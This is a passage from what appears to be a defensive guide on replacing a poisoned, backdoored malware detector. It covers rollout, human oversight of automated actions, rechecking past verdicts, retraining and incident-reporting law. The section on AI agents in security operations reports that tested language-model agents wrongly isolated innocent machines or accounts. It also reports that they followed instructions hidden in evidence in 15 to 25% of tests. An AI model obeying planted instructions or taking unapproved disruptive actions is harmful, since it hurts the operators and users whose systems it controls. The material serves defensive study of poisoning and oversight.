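These figures all assume a constant attack rate, but an attacker may notice the new detector. Once the canaries have it, the attacker may be able to get a copy and find that the trigger no longer works. The other 99% of the fleet is still exposed for up to a day, so the attacker would have a strong incentive to attack those machines immediately. CISA, the FBI and ACSC give a similar warning about security patches, which attackers study to learn what they can exploit on unpatched machines. This is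 a good reason to have an interim rule in place before the rollout starts, and to keep the wait short once the canaries have shown no problems.

The order of the rings also affects exposure. Microsoft suggests that customers update their less valuable machines before their most valuable ones, which is sensible for routine updates. After a poisoning attack, though, the valuable machines may be the attacker's targets. If 50,000 machines face most of the risk, updating them after four hours instead of 24 cuts their exposure from 1.2 million machine-hours to 200,000. They could form the first ring after the canary, with staff ready to repair them if the update fails.

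Staged releases can also be frequent. Cloudflare reports that it started more than 50 staged releases of one system in seven days in April 2026, often with several under way at once. Automatic monitoring and rollback make this possible. A vendor that has to check each ring by hand would need much longer, and it is unlikely to be able to build that automation during an incident.

### Older versions and machines that are offline

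Customers who stay one or two versions behind to avoid new faults can end up keeping a poisoned detector. Suppose versions 42 to 48 are poisoned and version 49 is the replacement. A customer who always stays two versions behind will move to version 47 when the vendor releases version 49, and won't get the clean model until the vendor releases version 51. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC want vendors to let customers control their own update schedules, but they warn that delaying updates also creates risks.

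The vendor can avoid this conflict by putting the new model into every version it still supports, so that customers get the clean detector without any other changes. CrowdStrike similarly prepared fixes for all Windows sensors from version 7.11 onwards after its outage. The vendor has to test the new model with each version, and it should tell customers plainly that the older versions contained a poisoned model.

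Customers' own schedules add to the delay. If 5% of the example fleet waits another week after the vendor's rollout ends, that adds 8.4 million machine-hours, or about half as much again as the whole staged rollout. A vendor can ask these customers to make an exception, but some will have good reasons to refuse, such as having medical equipment that they must test after every change. Those customers need the interim protection for longer.

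A laptop that is switched off throughout the rollout still has the poisoned model when it starts again. In the CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, being offline protected some machines, because they didn't connect during the 78 minutes when the faulty rule was being distributed. The laptop should download the newest approved detector before it opens any new files, skipping any versions in between. If that isn't practical, it can get verdicts from the cloud until the download finishes. If the team halted the rollout while the laptop was off, the laptop should get the interim protection instead.

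Some machines, such as those on isolated industrial networks, never connect to the vendor. Their owners have to carry the update over by hand, and the vendor may not know which version these machines are running. For the rest, the team can use its record of each machine's version to find those the rollout missed. It shouldn't consider the rollout finished just because it has offered the update to everyone.

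A machine that has crashed can't download a rollback. Weston told CRN that after the CrowdStrike outage, customers complained of having to fly to oil rigs by helicopter to repair computers. In August 2025, Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a Windows PC that can't start properly download a fix from a separate recovery system. It is on by default in the Home edition of Windows 11, but administrators have to enable it on business computers. A team should check that it is enabled before the first canary gets the new detector.

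In November 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of a feature that restores a PC to an exact earlier state. After a poisoning attack, that state may include the poisoned detector, so anyone who restores a machine this way should update the detector before putting the machine back into use.

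## Human oversight of automated responses

Approving the new detector for release doesn't settle which actions it may take without human approval. A vendor makes the release decision a few times, once for each deployment ring, while the decision to act on a verdict comes up thousands of times a day, often on machines whose owners choose the settings. The team can make these decisions separately. For example, it might deploy the detector to the whole fleet within a day but limit it to raising alerts on hospital servers for the first month.

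Limiting the new detector to alerts is useful after a poisoning attack because the team wants to deploy it everywhere quickly but knows little about its mistakes on live systems. Alerts alone don't stop malware, though, so the team has to choose which actions the detector may take by itself.

### Ranking actions by the harm they can do

| Action | Harm if the verdict is wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
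| Raising an alert | An analyst loses some time | Close the alert |
| Quarantining a file | A program stops working | Restore the file, if the machine still runs |
| Isolating a machine | Its users lose the network, and a server's users lose the service | Reconnect it |
| Disabling an account | A person or an automated job loses access to every system | Reactivate it and restart failed jobs |
| Deleting data | The owner may lose it for good | Restore a backup, if one exists |

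The team should rank each automated action together with the kind of system it affects, because the harm an action can do depends on its target. McAfee's 2010 update quarantined one Windows file and disabled whole machines, which is worse than isolating a single laptop. An isolated machine should keep its connection to the management server so that the team can undo a mistake remotely.

A detector rarely needs to delete files, because quarantine stops a malicious file from running and preserves it as evidence. Deletion is harder to reverse, as Microsoft found when Defender removed shortcuts in 2023. The simplest protection is to give the detector no permission to delete files.

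### Forms of oversight

Requiring a person to approve each action before it is taken gives the best protection against a harmful mistake, provided that the person notices it. However, it also lets an attack continue if nobody is available.

With a cancellation period, the product announces an action and carries it out after, say, ten minutes unless someone objects. The action goes ahead even if nobody is watching, so this suits cases where doing nothing is the greater risk. In the meantime, the product can use a milder measure, such as blocking a file from running or making an account's owner log in again.

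A limit on actions per hour reduces the damage from a sudden failure. The example fleet handles 100 million files a day and produces about 400 alarms an hour, so the team might allow 1,000 quarantines an hour. If the new detector then flagged a Windows file on 500,000 machines, the product would stop after 1,000 quarantines and alert an analyst. However, a real outbreak could also reach the limit, and an attacker might use it up with junk files.

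A separate limit for each file reduces both problems. Once the product has quarantined the same file on 50 machines, it could pause until an analyst reviews the file, then apply the analyst's decision to the whole fleet. An offline machine can't check a central count, so it needs its own limit, such as a ban on quarantining more than one system file.

In after-the-fact review, the detector acts immediately, and analysts then check its actions and reverse mistakes. This only makes sense for reversible actions. As in a replay, analysts should start with the most common files, but they also need to check a random sample, because only that gives a fair estimate of the detector's error rate.

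All of these controls start with an alarm, so they can't catch malware that the detector labels harmless, which is the error a leftover trigger would cause. Checking a random sample of the files labeled harmless won't help much. If the detector misses 500 malicious files a day among 100 million, analysts who check 480 files a day will find one about every 14 months. It's better for them to check files that contain features of the known trigger or that a second detector flags.

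### Why people can't approve everything

At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the example fleet produces 9,600 alarms a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, approving them all takes

9,600 × 10 / 60 = 1,600 hours

or 200 eight-hour shifts every day. Few organisations could staff that, and the work would be monotonous. Only about 100 of the 9,600 alarms are false, so an analyst who handles 48 in a shift would meet a false one roughly every second day. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99% of the time.

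Bursts of alarms make the problem worse. Ten analysts can together handle 60 alarms an hour, so the last machine in a burst of 600 would wait ten hours.

The team can reduce the review work by deciding once per file rather than once per alarm. If the 9,600 alarms concern 1,200 different files, the work falls to 200 hours, or 25 shifts, though each mistake then affects every machine that has the file. The team can also let the product act alone when a second, independently trained detector agrees, and send only the disagreements to people. If the two detectors agree on 9,000 alarms, the remaining 600 take 100 hours to review.

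Suppose the team can staff ten shifts a day, enough for 480 reviews. It might use 240 for alarms that involve servers or accounts and 240 for a random sample of routine quarantines. A vendor's analysts are well placed to judge a file that appears at many customers, but the customer's own staff should approve isolating an important server.

### How well people catch mistakes

No controlled experiment seems to have measured how often security analysts catch a detector's wrong verdicts. Most of the evidence on trust in automation comes from other fields. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that use security tools, summarises this research, which describes errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it. A systematic review of decision aids for doctors found that wrong advice led to errors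 of commission, and that the effort of checking the advice contributed to them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and similar over-reliance on AI in medical diagnosis. It adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Security analysts are very likely susceptible too, but we can't estimate from these findings how many mistakes they would miss.

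False alarms push analysts towards ignoring a detector. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), qualitative studies of security teams link large numbers of alerts, uneven quality and missing context to alarm fatigue and worse decisions. If a replacement detector raises many false alarms in its first week, analysts may keep dismissing its alarms after the team has fixed it. The paper also notes that few studies have tested how displaying a detector's confidence changes what analysts do.

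Showing analysts an explanation of the verdict doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. People also rely less on a tool if they have to decide before they see its answer. With a detector, the analyst would see what the file does and where it came from, record a decision, and only then see the score. This takes longer, so the team could reserve it for the most harmful actions and for the random sample.

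### Studies of AI agents in security operations

Many security teams now use AI agents to investigate alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security team, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The researchers built an agent that collects evidence about an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The agent can read the team's systems but can't change them.

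From late April to the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 tickets they chose themselves. They kept at least part of its text in 98 reports but accepted its verdict in only 72. In 34 cases they deleted its recommended action without proposing another. They never added an action or chose a stronger one.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analysts kept the verdict | Analysts removed the recommended action |
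|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

The 38 and 22 in the third column are derived from the paper's totals. In these figures, analysts were quite willing to restrain the agent but never overruled it when it said an alert was harmless. The agent may have been right every time, but there is no way to tell from the study, because the researchers didn't measure accuracy and the analysts had seen the agent's reasoning before deciding. These untested "benign" verdicts matter most for a team worried about a leftover trigger.

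In seven cases the agent said "malicious" and the analyst said "benign". The researchers considered one a clear mistake by the agent, which had read about a piece of malware in the alert's reference link and reported it as present on the computer. They thought the other six could have been judged either way.

Analysts also had local knowledge that the agent lacked. Of the 26 "uncertain" tickets they closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in general but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. A vendor's detector also lacks this knowledge, which is a good argument for letting customers approve disruptive actions on their own systems.

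Analysts used the agent much more once its findings were easier to check. They put only three tickets through it in the first four weeks. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the web pages and logs behind its findings, and analysts used it for 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. The researchers treat this only as an observation, since three tickets are too few for a proper comparison. But it fits the earlier research on explanations and suggests that an approval screen should show the original evidence alongside the detector's summary.

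Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its most frequent users 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, compared with the analysts' estimates of how long the work takes manually. With the same savings, approving every alarm in the example fleet would still take 100 to 140 shifts a day.

They also summarise two other studies of analysts. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to language models over ten months, and found that they mostly wanted help with writing and interpreting data, and made the decisions themselves. Kramer and colleagues worked with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, and found that summaries a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Analysts working with the model produced more readable and consistent summaries with less effort.

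Letting an agent approve actions would save far more time, but the evidence for doing so is poor. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated break-ins each. Every attack began with a deceptive email and progressed to stolen passwords, access to other machines and data theft. The models could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset user accounts.

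| Model | Tests in which it took any action | Tests with at least one wrong action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also acted against innocent machines or accounts. They took slightly more than four wrong actions for every ten right ones. They also followed instructions that Barnes had hidden in the evidence, doing so in 15 to 25% of tests when the text was tailored to the scenario.

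These results probably overstate the problem today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, and Barnes's instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Barnes also didn't compare the models with human analysts. Still, an attacker who has corrupted one model will look for a way to influence the next one. An agent that reads the attacker's files shouldn't make the final decision to isolate a server unless the team has tested it against planted instructions.

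### Attack speed and the case for automatic action

The strongest argument against waiting for approval is that attackers move fast. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they accessed to another, an interval known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the average was 65% faster than a year earlier, and that one intruder began copying data out within four minutes.

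Even if the alarm sounds at the moment of entry, an analyst who needs ten minutes per alarm has to start within 19 minutes to finish before the average breakout. In the burst of 600 alarms, ten analysts would have started on only about 20 in those 19 minutes. No person could approve a response within 27 seconds.

Many criminal groups break in and then hand their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A minor alert may therefore already be the start of a serious attack, although the 22 seconds is the time before the hand-off, not the time before the attack does its damage.

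Both companies sell security products and services, so they have an interest in making speed look essential. Other intruders are much slower. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the median time attackers stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Koreans working undercover in IT jobs. A ten-minute review would make little difference in such cases. Someone who spends weeks poisoning a detector may well be as patient, at least until the trigger stops working.

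The case for human approval is that automatic action repeats a detector's mistake on every machine as quickly as it stops malware. An attacker can exploit this by making the detector flag harmless files. In the 2013 attack on Microsoft, a person reviewing the flagged printer installer would have had a fair chance of stopping the harm.

A simple model shows when approval is worth the delay. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are false and *s* the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop. Let *h* be the harm of a wrong action and *g* the average harm from waiting when the alarm is correct. Approval is better than immediate action if

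*p* × *s* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

In the example fleet, *p* is about 1%. If reviewers stop 80% of wrong actions, requiring approval makes sense only when a wrong action does at least about 119 times as much harm as the delay. Harm that large is unlikely for an obscure program on one laptop but quite possible for a server that a hospital depends on. If half of the alarms were false, the required ratio would drop to about 1.25, and approval would make sense for far more actions.

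The model leaves out the time analysts spend and the correct alarms they wrongly reject, both of which weaken the case for requiring approval. It also treats alarms as separate events, so a per-file limit can be worthwhile for common files even when requiring approval for every alarm isn't.

### Relaxing oversight as evidence accumulates

For a newly replaced detector, *p* is uncertain, so it makes sense to start with strict controls and loosen them later. The settings below are a starting point based on reasoning, because nobody seems to have tested such a schedule after a poisoning attack.

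| Action | In the first days | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alert | Automatic | Automatic |
| Quarantining a file on a few machines | Automatic, with a low hourly limit and review the same day | Automatic, with a higher limit and review of a random sample |
| Quarantining a file on many machines | Approval once for each file | Automatic if a second detector agrees, otherwise approval |
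| Isolating a laptop | Ten-minute cancellation period | Automatic, with an hourly limit |
| Isolating a server or disabling an account | Approval, with a milder restriction in the meantime | Approval for critical systems, a cancellation period for others |
| Deleting data | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Files that the new detector flags and that also match a well-tested rule for the attacker's trigger should be an exception. The product can quarantine them immediately from the first day because two separate methods point to the same attack.

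The team should decide in advance what counts as a good result, such as 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of quarantines are wrong. If analysts check 500 randomly chosen quarantines and find five mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.1%, which passes. At 240 random-sample reviews a day, this check would take just over two days.

A detector's accuracy on one type of action is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. A detector that makes few mistakes on office laptops may still misjudge the unusual software on a factory server. If it flags only four servers a week for isolation, the team will need almost a year and a half to collect 300 cases. The team may never have enough evidence to stop requiring human approval for such actions, but it doesn't need to stop when there are so few to review.

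All of this assumes that reviewers notice mistakes. If they just follow the detector, a long run of approvals shows only that they trust it. The team can test this by mixing in alarms about programs it knows to be harmless. If analysts reject 40 of 50, they catch about 80% of such mistakes, which gives the team a measured value for *s*. Approving a test alarm should have no effect on the program.

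*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulation in which analysts gradually relaxed their oversight of an AI assistant called CyberAlly. They first checked all its suggestions by hand, then intervened only when necessary as the suggestions proved accurate and their trust grew. Relaxing oversight gradually is sensible, but after a poisoning attack, a record of accurate suggestions is weak evidence that a detector is safe, because one with a hidden trigger is also accurate on nearly everything. Before relaxing any control, the team should rerun the varied attack files from the earlier tests.

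The product should also return to the stricter settings, without waiting for a meeting, if analysts find more mistakes than the team has agreed to accept. A newly trained version should start with stricter settings too, perhaps for a shorter time if it differs little from the last one.

### Who may take the detector offline

In an emergency, people need to know who can stop the detector. CoSAI's framework has an example table of roles that organisations can adapt. In the table, "responsible" means doing the work, "accountable" means answering for the decision, "consulted" means giving advice, and "informed" means being told about the decision.

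| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
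| Write the report afterwards | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The incident commander decides whether to take the model offline, an engineer carries out the decision, and lawyers advise. Microsoft also recommends putting one person in command and says that this person needn't be the most technically expert member of the team.

CoSAI wrote the table with language models in mind, so it needs some changes for a malware detector. It has no role for the analysts who watch the alerts or the customers who lose protection. It also covers only taking the whole model offline, but a detector team can switch off automatic quarantine and keep the alerts. This is usually the better first step when the detector starts flagging harmless files, because people can still see possible attacks.

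It seems reasonable to let any analyst on duty pause automatic actions for an hour, and to require the incident commander's approval to extend the pause or withdraw the detector. The team should get legal advice on likely cases beforehand, because consulting a lawyer at night could take longer than the McAfee or CrowdStrike failure took to spread. Microsoft recommends a culture in which nobody fears blame for raising an alarm early, since a late escalation can do much more harm than an unnecessary one.

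However, an attacker who can provoke false positives may want the team to pause quarantine just before the real attack. Pausing it for one file or one group of machines helps the attacker less than pausing it everywhere. Long incidents also exhaust people, and Microsoft warns that exhaustion harms judgment, so the team should name at least one deputy with the same authority as the incident commander.

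### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
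- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Most systems can meet the human oversight requirement without a person approving every action. The main exception is systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A malware detector with hourly limits, reversible quarantine and an emergency switch could probably meet the requirement, as long as its operators had the training and time to use these controls.

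Most security detectors are unlikely to fall under Article 14, because the law doesn't classify them as high-risk. One high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and cloud computing. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this category excludes systems used only for cybersecurity, such as those that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses.

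McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists cybersecurity monitoring of energy networks as outside the high-risk category. But a system that looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data to monitor the grid's stability or shutdown procedures is inside it. A product that does both would probably count as high-risk if a government has officially designated the operator as critical.

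Detectors built into regulated products, such as medical devices, may also be high-risk, but only if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that high-risk systems can include cybersecurity components whose failure could endanger people or property, and count both false positives and false negatives as failures. An example might be a detector inside a hospital infusion pump that could quarantine the software controlling the dose. Ordinary antivirus software on an office computer wouldn't qualify.

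According to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, a preliminary interpretation treated AI-based cybersecurity components of internet-connected devices as high-risk. Makers of these devices should therefore check the final guidelines. Article 14 won't apply directly to detectors built into aircraft or machinery, which the EU regulates under separate laws.

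A detector that watches employees could be high-risk for a different reason. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system may qualify if its output heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers, even when a manager makes the final decision. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats might meet that test, though this is an inference from the general rule.

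None of these obligations applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply to the critical-infrastructure and employment categories from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities that use high-risk systems have to comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining the same model on cleaned data probably wouldn't count as a significant change. Replacing it with a different kind of model, or letting it disable accounts when it could previously only raise alerts, might well count, so a vendor with a high-risk detector should determine which changes count before it needs an emergency replacement.

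## Correcting past verdicts and reporting the incident

Replacing a poisoned detector doesn't correct its past verdicts. Malware that the old model missed may have been running for weeks, and harmless programs may still be in quarantine. The team therefore has to recheck the verdicts from each machine's period of exposure, which it has already worked out from its release records. Nobody seems to have published an account of such a recheck after a poisoning attack, so the procedure below is based on reasoning and on existing features of security products.

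### Rechecking old verdicts

1. Collect the stored files and messages that the poisoned versions judged, along with each verdict, its date and the machines involved. Remove duplicates.
2. Run the new detector and the rule for the attacker's trigger on all of them.
3. Make one list of items that have changed from harmless to malicious, and another of items that have changed from malicious to harmless.
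4. Rank each list by the harm that the old verdict may have done.
5. Have analysts investigate the first list and restore items from the second.
6. Search event records for traces of the confirmed malware on machines whose files the team never stored.

Ranking matters because the lists can be long. Suppose a machine fleet ran the poisoned model for 63 days, from 12 March to 14 May. In the earlier rollback example, that model missed 95 triggered files a day, and the replacement catches 90 of them, so the recheck finds 5,670. If the team also rechecks 500 million distinct harmless files at a false-positive rate of one in a million, it gets 500 false alarms as well. Analysts who can review 480 files a day need about 13 days to review all 6,170.

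Analysts should review wrongly quarantined programs in order of how common they are, starting with the most common. Missed malware needs a different order because it may be most dangerous when it is rare. Someone who poisons a detector to reach one company might send the file to a single machine. Analysts should therefore start with files that match the trigger rule and ran on an important server or under an administrator's account, and leave files that nobody opened for later.

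### Investigating missed intrusions

Deleting a missed file is rarely enough if it has already run. Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another, according to CrowdStrike, so a file from March could have led to stolen passwords and several other infected computers by May. Analysts need to find out when the file first ran, which programs it started, which addresses it contacted and which accounts it used, then look for the same traces elsewhere. Some of those traces will lead to tools that never carried the trigger and that no version of the detector flagged.

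The investigation depends on logs that may already have been deleted. If a company keeps logs for 30 days and suspends deletion when it confirms the attack on 27 April, it has lost the logs from the first 16 days of the exposure. Waiting until the new detector arrives on 14 May increases the loss to 33 days. CoSAI recommends setting retention goals when designing a system, because storage limits prevent keeping everything.

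Files that the team never stored are harder to recheck, because a detector can't score a fingerprint. The team has to scan the machines instead, and malware may have deleted itself by then. A vendor could store each file's extracted features, which take less space, and run the new model on those, but only if the new model uses the same features. If the logs and the file are both gone, the team should record the verdict as unknown and tell the machine's owner.

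### Retrospective detection in existing products

Security companies call a later change of verdict retrospective detection. Cisco's *Retrospective Disposition Changes* describes how it works in the company's firewall. The firewall looks up a file's verdict in Cisco's cloud, and that verdict may later change from clean to malware or the reverse. If the firewall looked up the file within the past week, the cloud notifies it of the change, and the firewall can act automatically the next time it detects someone sending the file.

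This would cover only the last seven days of a 63-day exposure. It would catch most popular files, because firewalls continually request verdicts on them, but it would miss a file that the attacker sent to one target in March. Acting on a file only when it is next transmitted would also leave the copy already on the target's laptop untouched.

Other Cisco products deal with existing copies. A report in Umbrella, Cisco's web-security service, lists files that users were allowed to download but that later analysis found malicious, so that an administrator can clean up. In the forum post *AMP for Endpoints Simple Custom Detection quarantine event missing*, a user called Paladin quotes documentation for Cisco's endpoint product. According to the documentation, adding a file to a custom detection list also quarantines copies the service has already seen on an organisation's machines. Paladin was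 asking for help because the product had detected a listed file but not quarantined it. One forum post is little evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason to check that each file has been removed.

### Restoring what the detector wrongly removed

The new detector's "harmless" verdict shouldn't be enough to release a file from quarantine, because the old detector may have been right about it. Analysts can compare the file with a copy from its developer, check its digital signature or run it on an isolated machine. They need to check each file only once, even if it is on thousands of machines. Check Point's *Managing Quarantined Files* describes a console that shows how many devices have quarantined each file and can restore it on all of them at once.

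The team should update the cloud verdict and remove any rule against the file before restoring it, or the product may quarantine it again. It should also check whether the owner has since installed a newer version, which the restored file could overwrite. Some products delete quarantined files after a set period, in which case the owner needs a backup or a fresh copy. The team should recheck machines the product isolated and accounts it disabled in the same way.

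A mail system may be able to remove a missed phishing message from inboxes, but the team still has to contact anyone who clicked the link or entered a password. When the team releases wrongly blocked mail, it should keep the original date and add a note explaining the delay, so recipients can tell whether a message still matters. A two-month-old invoice may still matter, but a login code will have expired.

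### Reopening the training pipeline

Once the new detector is running everywhere, the team can resume regular retraining. It makes sense to bring data sources back one at a time, starting with the ones an outsider would find hardest to influence:

| Source | Checks before it returns |
|---|---|
| Malware recovered by the team's analysts and programs obtained from developers | Confirm that the attacker had no access to the labelling system |
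| Samples from other security companies | Record the original uploader and check labels independently |
| Public uploads and users' spam reports | Limit each contributor's share and hold samples back before training |
| The source of the poison | Find out how the attacker used it, fix that, then apply all the checks above |

Holding samples back for a few weeks gives analysts time to notice a burst of similar uploads and other companies time to correct bad labels. CoSAI also recommends tracking how user input enters training data and what effect it has. A team can measure that effect by training one model with a returning source and one without it, then comparing them on trusted files and variants of the known trigger. The team should allow for the normal disagreement between any two training runs. This test won't reveal a new trigger if none of the test files contains it.

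Limiting how much data each account can supply forces an attacker to use more accounts, but how many depends on the attack's aim. Suppose no account may supply more than 0.01% of the training data. In Shan and colleagues' malware experiment, the attacker poisoned 1% of the data and would have needed 100 accounts. Lan and colleagues sometimes needed only five cloned apps among about 32,000 to get one harmless app flagged. The limit would allow three apps per account, so two accounts would be enough. The team should therefore also look for accounts that upload similar files or register at the same time.

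### Watching for a second attack

An attacker whose trigger stops working may plant another one, look for files that the new detector misses without a trigger, or try to cause false alarms. About seven weeks after the March 2013 attack on Microsoft, someone began sending it junk files, apparently to probe its rules. Two quiet weeks after a rollout are therefore weak evidence that the attacker has given up.

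The team should keep running the trigger rule on customers' files and incoming training data, even after the new detector no longer needs it. If triggered files suddenly stop arriving while related break-ins continue, the attacker has probably noticed the change. A series of nearly identical files with steadily falling scores suggests that someone is testing the detector. These interpretations are inferred from how attackers would have to work, and a patient attacker with a private copy of an on-machine model could do all the testing without the team seeing it.

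Independent checks are more useful against an attack that leaves no such signs. Analysts can regularly check whether the detector missed malware found by other means, such as during break-in investigations, and whether the missed files share an unusual feature.

### How much to disclose

Affected customers need to know which detector versions were poisoned, when their machines ran them, whether the detector missed attacks or flagged harmless files, and what to check. They can use this information without knowing the exact trigger. Other security companies need more detail because their training data may contain the same poisoned samples. They could search for the samples using fingerprints, details of the uploading accounts and a description of the trigger.

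If the team publishes the trigger too early, anyone could add it to malware and attack machines that still run the poisoned model. Secrecy is less useful against the original attacker, who will probably notice that the trigger has stopped working. A sensible order is to share the trigger privately with companies that use the same feed, then publish it once nearly all machines have the replacement or a rule that blocks the trigger. The team can keep its tracing methods and monitoring details private for longer, because these would help the attacker hide the next attempt.

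### Reporting duties in late 2026

The law may decide part of this for the team. The main rules on security incidents in the EU and for US critical infrastructure are:

| Rule | Who it covers | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026 |
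| NIS2, an EU directive | Operators in important sectors, including cloud and managed security providers | The same three stages in the 2022 text | Applies through national laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None, as it sets security requirements | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| CIRCIA, a US law | Critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for ransom payments | Final rule pending on 10 November 2026 |

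The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the most relevant law for a vendor. It requires manufacturers to report "severe" incidents. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network. A released detector with a working trigger very probably meets both conditions.

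It is sometimes less clear whether poisoning a detector counts as a severe incident. The law's example is an attacker getting malicious code into the channel for security updates. A poisoned detector reaches customers through that channel but contains no malicious code, and the attacker may have uploaded files to a public feed without breaking into anything. The law also counts incidents as severe if they affect a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase users' risk, and this seems to cover training. It is harder to say whether a small drop in overall detection, or false alarms about one obscure app, would be severe. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026, but according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it isn't binding.

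If the attacker has used the trigger to get malware onto customers' machines, the vendor may also have to report an actively exploited vulnerability. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. If the vendor catches the poison before releasing a detector, it probably has no duty to report. In *CRA Reporting*, Brombach (2026) reads the law as covering incidents in development systems only if they could compromise products in use. The vendor can still report a near miss voluntarily, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering doing so when the classification is uncertain. A company that trains a detector only for its own use isn't selling a product, so the Act shouldn't apply to it as a manufacturer.

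The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, long before tracing is likely to finish. The early warning can be short, though. In it, the manufacturer has to state whether it suspects a malicious act and, where known, list the EU countries where the product is available. The manufacturer sends the report to a national incident-response team and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA through a single platform, which was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

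The vendor can mark details such as the trigger as sensitive and ask the national team to delay passing the report to other countries. One accepted reason for a delay is that a fix is coming soon and sharing the report immediately would do more harm than good. The vendor must still inform affected users, and the authorities may do so if the vendor takes too long. Reporting doesn't in itself increase the vendor's liability.

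NIS2 is more likely to apply to a hospital or power company that suffers a break-in because its detector missed something. Separate rules define a significant incident for cloud companies, managed security providers and some other digital businesses. In the copy published by Springlex (2024), the criteria include a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, and malicious unauthorised access that could severely disrupt operations. Breaking into a provider's labelling system might meet the second criterion, but only uploading files to a public feed probably wouldn't.

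Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the manipulation of training data. Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property. Most security detectors aren't high-risk, so neither article is likely to apply to an antivirus vendor.

In the United States, only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Others can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure. CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA, the pending reporting mandate, listed unauthorised access made possible by a supply-chain compromise as a reportable incident. That might cover a break-in through a poisoned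 detector, but probably not a poisoned detector that led to no break-in, and the final rule may differ. Other duties can apply if an intruder took personal data or the victim is a bank, so the team needs legal advice in each country where it has customers.

### Channels for sharing the incident

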